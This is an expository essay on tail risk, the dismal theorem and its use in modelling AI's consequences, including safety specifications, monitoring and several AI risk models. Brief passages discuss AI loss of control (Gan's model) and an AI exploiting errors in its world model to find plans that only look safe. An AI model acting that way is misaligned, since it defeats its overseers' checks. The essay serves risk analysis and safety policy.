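Cost-benefit analysts usually multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. Very unlikely outcomes tend to add little to the total, so leaving them out does no harm. But *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) showed that, under certain conditions, the total grows without limit as the analyst includes worse and less likely outcomes. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. If it applied to a whole-world consequence model, the model's answer would depend almost entirely on events that nobody has seen.

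### How the dismal theorem works

The argument starts from a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), in which probability shrinks exponentially or faster as outcomes get more extreme. An analyst who knows the average and spread of a normal distribution can calculate that an outcome more than five standard deviations below the average has a probability of about one in 3.5 million.

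In practice the analyst must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be larger than the estimate. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. With ten observations, the probability of an outcome that far out is about one in 3,700. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin in the technical sense, because the data contain few extreme events.

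The second part of the argument is that, in the standard formula, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. An extra dollar is worth c^(−α) to someone with consumption c, where α measures aversion to risk (the same quantity as φ in DICE and η in the Ramsey rule). If α is 2, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as valuable when it falls to a hundredth.

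Weitzman applies the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption. Each equal step down the tail therefore divides consumption by the same factor and multiplies the value of an extra dollar by a fixed amount. The probability shrinks too slowly to offset this, so in his model people would give up an infinite amount today for one certain extra unit of consumption in the distant future. Discounting takes a fraction of that amount, which is still infinite, so the choice between Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's would no longer matter.

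Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, list four assumptions behind the theorem. People are averse to risk at every level of consumption. Consumption growth equals an average plus a random disturbance multiplied by a scale factor. The analyst doesn't know the scale factor and starts by giving it a fat-tailed distribution. Finally, the analyst has a finite number of observations.

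The last of these always holds, but the third is open to dispute. Weitzman chose that starting distribution to represent complete ignorance. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, points out that another standard way of representing ignorance, the principle of maximum entropy, leads to a thin tail. The answer can therefore be infinite or finite depending on how the analyst represents ignorance.

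Climate evidence doesn't settle how fat the tail is. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution to the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. In both, the chance of at least 3 °C is 50% and the chance of at least 4.5 °C is 15%. The chance of 10 °C or more is 1.4% in the fat-tailed distribution and less than one in a million in the thin-tailed one.

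### A lower limit on consumption

Weitzman knew that nobody would pay an infinite amount, so he set a minimum level of consumption based on what people will pay to avoid a small chance of death. The value of avoiding death, V, is measured in years of consumption. If V is 100, which he considers roughly right for an individual, a person would pay about 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. The value of avoiding the end of civilisation is presumably much higher.

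In one of his examples, V is 1,000, α is 2 and the chance of a catastrophe that ends life is 0.5%. Society would pay 83% of its consumption to avoid that catastrophe, before any discounting. The same equations give the other rows of this table.

| V, in years of consumption | Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Willingness to pay to avoid a 0.5% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
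| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The result is now finite, but it depends on the value assigned to civilisation, and nobody knows how to choose that number. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) raises two difficulties. The value of civilisation might be the sum of the values of the lives in it, or it might be more. It also isn't clear that the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, which is often used to value lives, should determine what anyone owes to humanity.

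A model with fat-tailed risks can still produce usable results if it limits losses. Frank describes a study in which the economist Simon Dietz ran the PAGE model with such risks but capped the losses from climate change at 99% of consumption. If emissions continued as usual, the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $445 at a very low discount rate and $346 with higher values for time preference and risk aversion. Catastrophic risk raised the estimates far above those the US government had taken from the same model, but discounting still made a substantial difference. Weitzman's suggestion that the tail could outweigh discounting therefore doesn't hold for every plausible model.

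### When does the total stay finite?

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replaced the theorem with a version short enough to check by hand. Near zero, the probability density of consumption is roughly c^k, and a smaller k means a fatter tail. Utility is proportional to c^(1 − α). The contribution of each level of consumption to expected utility is therefore proportional to

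c^k × c^(1 − α) = c^(k + 1 − α)

Adding up these contributions all the way down to zero gives a finite total only if

2 + k − α > 0.

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the left side is 1, so expected utility is finite. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, the left side is −0.5, so expected utility is minus infinity. For each case, the table shows the size of the running total, without constant factors, as the analyst includes lower and lower levels of consumption.

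| Lowest consumption included, as a share of today's | α = 2.5, k = 1.5 | α = 3.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 198 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 1,998 |

In the first case, an analyst can ignore outcomes where consumption falls below 1% of today's level, and the result barely changes. In the second, the result depends on where the analyst stops. Nordhaus compares this with a building code that sets a minimum distance from an earthquake fault. As planners consider rarer and rarer earthquakes, the safe distance might settle near 100 metres, or it might rise without limit, passing 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres. It keeps rising only if the tail is very fat, rather than just fat, or if people are very averse to risk.

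### Nordhaus's replies

Nordhaus objects first to the idea that utility has no lower limit. Suppose an asteroid might destroy humanity and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under the standard formula, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. People don't behave this way, and it's hard to see why they should. Millner found this objection the most convincing of the main criticisms of the theorem. But he adds that even if every individual's utility has a lower limit, combining the preferences of a varied population can produce a social measure that has none, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate it.

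Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. He examined changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. From the shape of the tail, he estimated k at about 4.2 for all these disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. The theorem uses the value of an extra dollar instead of total utility, so it requires α to be at least 1 + k. Nordhaus uses a k of 3 as an illustration. That would require an α of at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

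This is useful evidence that severe losses are common and that their tail may not be fat enough for the theorem. However, the estimate for the worst disasters would require an α of only about 3.4, within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, takes from research on finance and the wider economy. The records also cover countries that could trade with their neighbours or receive aid, so a disaster that struck every country at once could be much worse.

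His remaining objection is that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would make expected utility very low whatever people did, so they would have no bearing on which policy to choose. The infinite value also applies only to the first unit of consumption that people guarantee to the future, and the value of adding more is finite. Conte and Kelly cite a proof that society would then never transfer more than half of its consumption to the future.

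Millner replies that cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but guarantees nothing for the future, so the result depends on how much the probability falls. In one of his cases, damage rises with the square of temperature and the probability of warming T falls in proportion to 1/T². If emission cuts don't make the tail of this distribution thinner, expected welfare is finite only when α is below 1.5. Adding a policy therefore doesn't always remove the problem, although this result still relies on a utility formula that Millner considers unsuitable for catastrophes.

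### Does it matter whether the answer is infinite?

In his 2011 answer to these criticisms, Weitzman called infinity a "side show" because an analyst can always remove it by limiting utility, temperature or damage. His concern was that the result would then depend heavily on the limit, and that nobody could defend one limit over another. He illustrated this with a rough calculation. The amount Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death implies that the value of a statistical life is about 200 years' income. If greenhouse gases reached 800 parts per million, the fat-tailed distribution would give a one-in-20 chance of at least 10 °C of warming. If that much warming is treated as the death of humanity, each person should pay about ten years' income to avoid the risk. Weitzman said the calculation had many serious flaws, but he thought it showed how hard it is to find a defensible upper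 limit.

He is right that the numbers are fragile, but a decision based on them can be less so. Conte and Kelly report a study in which people would pay 10% of consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption could fall to 0.5% of its current level, and 99% if it could fall to a ten-millionth. An economy without carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of output, according to a 2017 estimate from DICE. Both figures exceed that, so a government would make the same decision whichever it believed. But a different study, which assumed milder damage and temperature limits between 20 and 50 °C, found a willingness to pay of only 3 to 5%, which wouldn't justify that cost.

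Pindyck found that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He compared two distributions for warming this century, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C, and assumed that an extra dollar stops gaining value once warming reaches a certain temperature. If that temperature is 6 °C, his formulas give an extra dollar an average of 11.2 times today's value under the thin-tailed distribution and 9.0 times under the fat-tailed one. The thin-tailed figure is higher because that distribution makes warming between 2 and 4.5 °C about twice as likely. If the value keeps rising up to 15 °C, the fat-tailed figure is higher, at 17.0 compared with 13.0. An analyst therefore needs to know how bad the worst outcomes could be as well as how likely they are.

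Pindyck's other objection is that climate change is only one possible catastrophe. If society faced twelve and would pay 10% of output to avoid each one on its own, the total would be 120% of output. Weitzman himself listed others, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He argued that climate change was the most worrying, partly because people know so little about its limits, but someone could now make the same argument about AI.

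### Three distributions with the same mean and variance

Economists often summarise an uncertain quantity by its mean and its variance, a measure of spread. This summary can leave out a lot. Pindyck's three temperature distributions had the same mean and variance but implied very different willingness to pay.

An invented example shows how this can happen. In each row below, warming has a mean of 3 °C and a variance of 1. Expected losses come from the quadratic damage curve in DICE-2023 and the steeper curve Weitzman proposed. Willingness to pay is the share of consumption people would give up to avoid all the warming, calculated with the steeper curve and an α of 2.

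| Possible warming | Expected loss, DICE | Expected loss, Weitzman's curve | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C or 4 °C, equally likely | 3.5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 2.67 °C (90%) or 6 °C (10%) | 3.5% | 6.8% | 11% |
| 2.86 °C (98%) or 10 °C (2%) | 3.5% | 4.4% | 38% |

Under the quadratic, expected loss depends only on the mean and variance, so DICE gives the same figure for every row. With the steeper curve, the last row has the lowest expected loss but by far the highest willingness to pay, because people with an α of 2 would sacrifice a great deal to avoid its 2% chance of losing 97% of consumption.

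In *The Climate Policy Dilemma*, Pindyck (2012) concludes that trying out different temperature distributions gives policymakers little guidance. He thinks the economic effect of warming is the more important uncertainty, and possibly one that nobody can resolve. He still argues that any case for costly, immediate emission cuts must depend on the possibility of catastrophe, because the most likely outcomes don't justify them. Policymakers' strongest reason to act is therefore the risk they are least able to measure.

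### Limiting a probability instead of an average loss

Guaranteed safe AI avoids the infinite total because its specifications limit a probability, which can't exceed 1 however terrible the event. The second part of Weitzman's argument therefore doesn't apply.

The calculated chance of a rare disaster can depend heavily on how much data is available. Suppose that a cable overloads if demand rises more than five standard deviations above its average, and that the specification allows a one-in-a-million chance of this. If engineers know the spread of demand, the chance is one in 3.5 million and the plan passes. If they have estimated the spread from ten comparable days, the chance is one in 3,700 and the plan fails. With a hundred days, it would be about one in 800,000, still slightly too high. A grid operator can collect more days of data, but a regulator considering the first AI system of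 its kind may have no comparable cases.

A limit on probability also treats all serious accidents alike. Suppose the specification allows a 0.01% yearly chance of a serious accident. An AI whose worst accident would kill ten people and one whose worst accident would kill ten million both pass. An expected-loss calculation would at least show that the second is a million times worse.

Setting a separate limit for each size of harm, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, would help, but the limits need to fall quickly enough as the harm grows. Suppose the limit on accidents that kill at least N people is 0.001/N per year. Accidents that kill between 100 million and a billion people could then cause as many deaths on average as those that kill between 10 and 100. If the limit were 0.001/√N, each tenfold increase in size would roughly triple the permitted average, and the largest accidents would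 account for most of the expected deaths. As in Nordhaus's formula, the result depends on whether probability falls faster than harm grows, although here the size of the human population keeps the total finite.

A probability limit has a clear advantage when refusing an AI is also dangerous, as when a system that might help someone design a pathogen might also help doctors stop a pandemic. If approval and refusal both had infinite expected losses, an analyst couldn't subtract one from the other to see which was worse. The analyst could still compare the probability of disaster under each choice, although that wouldn't settle how much each disaster matters.

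### When the model itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens to a very small risk estimate when the argument for it might be flawed. One of their cases was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

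P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a model certifies a one-in-a-million risk. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and if it is wrong the risk is 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = about 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand. That is about a hundred times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the developers improved their proof until it certified one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand. To bring it near one in a million, they would have to reduce the chance of model error to about one in 10,000, or make sure that an error would rarely lead to disaster.

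The correction matters only for very small risks. If the modeled risk had been 10%, the same allowance for error would change it to 9.9%. A regulator can therefore use an imperfect model to reject clearly dangerous systems, but shouldn't take its smallest probabilities literally.

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model built on it and in the calculation. A computer-checked proof deals well with calculation mistakes, but it doesn't help if the world model omits people charging their cars early when they expect a power cut. Nuclear engineers have the same problem because their accident probabilities leave out failures nobody thought of.

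Both of the 1% figures in the example are guesses, so the total should not be read as a precise number. But treating the model as certainly right is also a guess, and a much less plausible one. A regulator could base the chance of error on how often comparable models have needed serious correction. The risk if the model is wrong is harder to estimate. Most errors in a grid model would cause no blackout, but an AI that searches for plans that look safe in the model may find the ones where the model's errors are most dangerous.

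### How a guarantee weakens over many steps

A small chance of error also builds up when an AI acts repeatedly. Suppose that the guarantee fails at any one step with a probability of at most ε, provided that it has held so far. The probability that it holds for all n steps is then at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at 0.001, each step is 99.9% safe, but after 1,000 steps the assurance falls to about 37%. An AI that plans an electricity grid every half hour would take 1,000 steps in three weeks. To keep 99% assurance, ε would have to be about one in 100,000 over that period and below one in a million over a year.

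The true probability of success may be higher than this bound. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the engineers entered the wrong capacity for a power line, and nothing else can go wrong. The number is either right or wrong throughout, so the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps safely is still 99.9%. The bound describes the worst case, in which every step adds a new chance of failure. An AI that keeps meeting new situations may come fairly close to this worst case.

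### Independent models, short approvals and monitoring

A regulator could require two models to certify the same action. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk falls from about one in 10,000 to about two in a million.

But independence is hard to achieve. If there is even a 0.1% chance that both models share a mistake, the total rises to about one in 100,000. Two teams may use the same data, train their models on the same text, or both assume that ten million households will respond independently to a message. A second model is most useful when its builders start from different evidence and a regulator checks the assumptions the models share, instead of just counting the models.

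Short approvals reduce n, which raises the assurance for each one. But renewing a half-hour approval 1,000 times gives no more assurance over the whole period than a single long approval, unless the operator learns something between renewals. Short approvals help because the operator can stop, or switch to the backup controller, once the grid no longer matches the model.

Monitoring has a large effect if it works. If a monitor catches 90% of failures early enough for the backup to prevent harm, the effective ε in the example falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the assurance over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. If it catches 99%, the assurance is about 99%. These figures assume that the monitor can detect the failures that matter. If the same engineers choose what to model and what to measure, they may overlook the same failure in both the model and the monitor.

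Climate economists have disagreed about how much it helps to monitor the climate and correct policy along the way. Nordhaus has argued that governments could change course if temperatures began to rise unexpectedly fast. Conte and Kelly describe simulations that support this, in which a planner learns enough within a few decades to rule out much of the extreme tail. Weitzman was less hopeful because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. If its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be around 650 a century later, compared with 280 before industrialization.

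AI decisions differ in timing in the same way. A grid controller's mistakes appear within minutes, and the operator can act on them. When regulators decide whether to let a developer publish a model's weights, they can't count on later corrections to make up for errors in the consequence model.

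## What do today's models of AI's consequences leave out?

Researchers have built several models of what AI might do to the economy, the climate or human survival, and the broadest of them closely resemble the climate models. Most were built to explore scenarios rather than for approval decisions. But a regulator looking for a consequence model would start with these, so it matters which harms they count and where their numbers come from.

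### GATE: growth and automation

In *GATE* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI presents what it calls an integrated assessment model of AI automation. Like DICE, GATE runs in a loop. Investment pays for chips, data centres and research, which add to "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks people do at work, and do each with fewer resources. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

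An imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest to maximise the present value of a typical household's consumption. The results include yearly projections of growth, consumption, investment, automation, and the division of computing power between training AI and running it. Users can change the inputs, such as how much computing power full automation would need. They can also choose whether the workers whose tasks AI takes over all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good.

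Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE omits the supply and quality of training data, assumes a fixed list of tasks, and leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI. Its three modules and two optional additions also don't cover accidents, misuse or loss of control, which is a bigger gap for an approval decision. One of the additions represents benefits of AI research that investors fail to capture, which lead society to invest too little in AI. GATE has no matching option for harm that AI does to other people, so switching this addition on can only strengthen the case for more AI.

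GATE models a single typical household, so it also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If automation costs one person $20,000 a year and brings another $30,000, average consumption rises. GATE could still help a regulator estimate what people would lose if an AI system were refused approval.

### DICE-AI: the climate cost of AI

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) does include a harm from AI, its contribution to climate change. Its model, DICE-AI, adds AI to DICE-2023 as a separate industry whose data centres and equipment cause more emissions per dollar of capital than the rest of the economy. In the model, AI also raises productivity and automates tasks, which makes the whole economy grow faster and emit more. Some AI applications reduce emissions, however, and others, such as better flood warnings, reduce the damage from a given amount of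 warming.

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously, so Ye and colleagues used two scenarios. AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did in the first, and resembles a new industrial revolution in the second. Every row of the table except the last assumes that governments keep today's weak climate policies.

| | No added AI | Like earlier information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
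|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| CO₂ emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Share of AI's economic gains offset by climate costs | – | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| The same share with the best carbon tax | – | 3.6% | 1.1% |

AI's useful applications are unlikely to cancel out its emissions. To do so, they would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% in the milder scenario and 90% in the other. A carbon tax favours investment in AI, because less warming means less damage to the economy on which the returns from AI depend.

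The range of results depends mainly on which scenario is right, which the simulations don't address. Ye and colleagues ran the model 2,000 times but varied only three inputs, all concerning AI's emissions or its help with adaptation. The industrial-revolution scenario reaches 4.2 °C of warming under current policies, just beyond the range in which Barrage and Nordhaus trust their damage function.

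In the table, at least three-quarters of AI's gains remain even with weak climate policy. This doesn't establish that AI is worthwhile, because the only costs in the calculation are climate damage and the expense of cutting emissions. DICE-AI leaves out cyberattacks, accidents, loss of control and the distribution of income. Two AI systems that raised output and emissions equally would get the same result, even if one of them also helped people make weapons.

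### Jones: how much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones adds the risk of human extinction to a growth model. In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. The model calculates how long people should keep using the AI.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing it therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. They should stop when this ratio, v, satisfies

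v = growth / risk = 10% / 1% = 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value (φ in DICE and η in the Ramsey rule). Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If γ is 1, then

v = 6 + ln(c),

which reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4 and consumption is 55 times today's. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, then

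v = 7c − 1,

which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's. People should then stop after 4.5 years, having taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year already costs 12% of consumption, and they should never start, whichever value γ has.

Stern's value of 1 for this parameter was part of the case for faster action on climate change. In this model, the same value justifies accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction, because extra consumption remains attractive even to very rich people. A regulator who borrowed the parameter from climate policy could therefore decide how much extinction risk to accept without realizing it.

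A second version treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when people adopt the AI. With γ at 2, raising yearly growth from 2% to 10% justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would justify only 7.1%, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. But if the AI also halved the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would be 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer.

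*The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* calls its yearly risks "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the answer changes as they vary. It also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Its model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree. A later extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, considered pausing AI. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code, and the corrected version recommends a pause for some parameter values.

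Jones's model is useful for showing what a regulator would have to believe to accept a given risk. The risk itself is an input that the model can't estimate, and doubling it from 1% to 2% changes the result from 40 years of AI use to none.

### Gan: a monthly limit on catastrophe

The newest model with an explicit chance of catastrophe allows safety research to reduce it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control, and the hazard at any time is

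λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of operating the current AI, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Slower progress reduces the hazard in any given month but exposes people to h for more months.

Suppose a regulator promises to keep the combined hazard from three leading companies below about 5% a month, and to delay no stage of progress by more than a year, so that a rival country can't catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final AI's hazard would be 57 times the limit without any safety research. Reducing it to the limit takes about 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if the companies put all their computing power into safety, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months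 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The companies do only safety research for a year while their supply of chips quadruples. They can then follow the original development path a year late, using an eighth of their computing power for it instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, at a cost of 13% of the value of five years' services.

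The 75%, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay all come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are judgements rather than estimates. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, including 25% from one group and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, although the forecasts don't all cover the same period or event.

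Gan reports that a lower starting risk would leave the required productivity unchanged, but this is because the scenario lowers the monthly limit in proportion. If the regulator kept the limit at 5% and the starting risk were 25%, the same formula would put the required productivity at about 35% instead of 57%. A regulator with a fixed standard of acceptable risk would therefore need to know the starting risk. The model also leaves out misuse and the rival's own decisions. Catastrophe risk and customers' losses are separate outputs, so the regulator still has to decide how much service to give up for each reduction in risk.

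### From a benchmark score to a ransomware loss

Narrower models can use more data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in a project led by the organisation SaferAI. One model concerns criminal gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through unpatched software. They steal the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. Without help from AI, the yearly loss is

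10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million.

The quality of the evidence varies along this chain.

| Link | Value without AI | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | An assumed 700 criminal groups, narrowed down using surveys and guesses |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | A judgement after three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine steps with chances of 50 to 90%, set by judgement with some survey data |
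| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | Surveys of recovery costs and ransoms |
| Effect of AI on the other links | None | Expert judgement |

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. BountyBench tests an AI on 40 real software vulnerabilities, and Cybench tests it on 40 hacking puzzles. Experts looked at particular tasks and estimated, for instance, how many gangs would attack if they had an AI that could solve those tasks. The benchmark scores are measured, but no data connect them to the number of gangs or to the gangs' success. Nine human experts made these estimates for the ransomware model. The researchers also had a language model play five invented experts for all nine models, and these results come from its answers for ransomware.

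| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs, with the best AI of October 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Chance of success, with the same AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Yearly loss, with the same AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Yearly loss, with an AI that can do every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the AI of October 2025, the top of the range for the yearly loss is about 200 times the bottom. If a regulator refused any AI that would push this loss above $500 million a year, even the stronger AI would pass when judged by the most likely loss, but both would fail when judged by the 95th percentile. The human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large.

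The calculation without AI passes a rough check. If every criminal in the business earned as much as those in the model, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, and the reported total for 2024 was $813 million. The check depends on the same assumed number of criminals, but it suggests the model has the right scale. There is no similar check on what AI adds, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

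The model also leaves out improved defences and new kinds of attack, and it does not treat rare, very costly attacks separately. Leaving out defences matters a great deal when deciding whether to release an AI, because companies could use the same AI to find and repair their weaknesses before a gang finds them. Even so, this model is the easiest of the models to criticise constructively. A police analyst who knows of 30 such gangs can replace the model's figure of 10 and see the estimated loss triple, and a security company with records of failed attacks could improve the estimate of the success rate.

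### When experts supply the whole answer

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that modellers depend on experts because AI risks have few precedents. It notes that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement, although nuclear experts can draw on decades of operating records. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting risk limits with Bayesian networks, the same kind of linked probabilities that SaferAI used. Experts can at least agree on most of the steps in a cyberattack. For catastrophic risks, people dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

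Researchers can instead ask experts for the final probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk. If current trends continue, they gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm (something like a million deaths or a $100 billion loss) within five years. With practical safety measures, they still gave each of the 24 a chance above 5%.

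These figures are hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they were different descriptions of the same few events, it could be close to 10%. A regulator would need to know how much the risks overlap, which again requires a model of how they arise. The survey also measures the risk from AI in general, so it is little help in estimating how much risk one more system would add.

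Another recent proposal, *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), would estimate risk, defined as expected harm, while a system is running. Its monitor compares an AI's behaviour with what it predicted and infers how much risk comes from the data, the hardware or the AI model. It then adjusts their use to keep total risk within a budget. Banerjee and Raju prove that this works under stated assumptions. But users have to supply both the budget and the rule that turns outcomes into harm, so CENTRY could help enforce a limit once people have agreed on that rule.

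### The dispute over the AI 2027 timeline model

Any model of AI's consequences also needs some idea of how fast AI will improve. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about rapid AI progress, with a model of when the key advances might happen. The model tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. That June, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, criticized the model at length. Much of the criticism concerned the shape of the growth curve.

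The shape of the growth curve matters. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one hour, and that the length of task it can do will double in the next six months. With exponential growth, every later doubling also takes six months. With superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, in this example 10% less.

| | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Task length after one year | 4 hours | 4.3 hours |
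| Time until AI can do a task of 2,000 hours, about a working year | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Task length after five years | 1,024 hours | Infinite |

After a year, the two curves are too close for noisy measurements to tell apart, as are rival damage functions under mild warming. The superexponential curve becomes infinite because its doubling times (6 months, 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on) add up to only 60 months. A modeller who chooses this curve therefore commits to forecasting that AI will pass any fixed task length within five years, before considering other evidence.

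The authors released a revised model on 8 June, which titotal thought met some of the objections but not most of them. They also replied that their model was imperfect but the least bad one available, and that publishing it had allowed people to criticise it. Others took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but found that it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* held that flawed models could be useful, even though its writer had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero in the simulation.

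Most of all, titotal objected to people basing major decisions on such a model. That objection is strong when a decision depends on a curve that nobody can justify. But a regulator planning when to have safety tests ready has to assume some rate of progress, and in the example the two curves give dates about two years apart. Preparing for the earlier date would be sensible if the tests are cheap and being late is dangerous. Banning a product today because the steeper curve predicts trouble in three years would be harder to justify. People can soon compare timeline forecasts with what happened, which is an advantage over estimates of climate damage in 2100.

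### How the models compare

| Model | Scope | Harm included | Source of the main numbers | Check against reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Automation and growth | None | Default values that users can change | Meant for exploring scenarios |
| DICE-AI (Ye and colleagues) | Growth, emissions and warming | Climate damage | DICE and published studies of AI | Most results lie decades ahead |
| Jones | Growth and extinction | Extinction, at a rate the user supplies | Value of life from data; invented risks | None intended |
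| Gan | AI companies' use of computing power | Loss of control | Forecasters' judgements | None yet |
| Murray and colleagues | Nine kinds of cyberattack | Yearly losses in dollars | Security surveys and expert judgement | Rough check of one model without AI |
| CENTRY (Banerjee and Raju) | One AI system in use | Whatever the user defines | The system's behaviour | Proofs under stated assumptions |
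| AI 2027 timeline model | Speed of AI progress | None | Past task lengths and judgement | Possible within a few years |

None of these could support a decision to release a general-purpose AI. An analyst who combined GATE's estimates of the benefits, SaferAI's of cyber losses and Gan's of the risk of losing control would have to convert between different measures of AI by judgement. GATE uses effective compute, SaferAI uses benchmark tasks, and Gan uses an index that runs from 0 to 1. DICE, by contrast, can connect emissions to economic damage because both halves of the model use the same temperature. Three conversions between the AI models, each wrong by a factor of three, could make the result wrong by a factor of 27, even if every model were right.

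## How well can social consequences be predicted?

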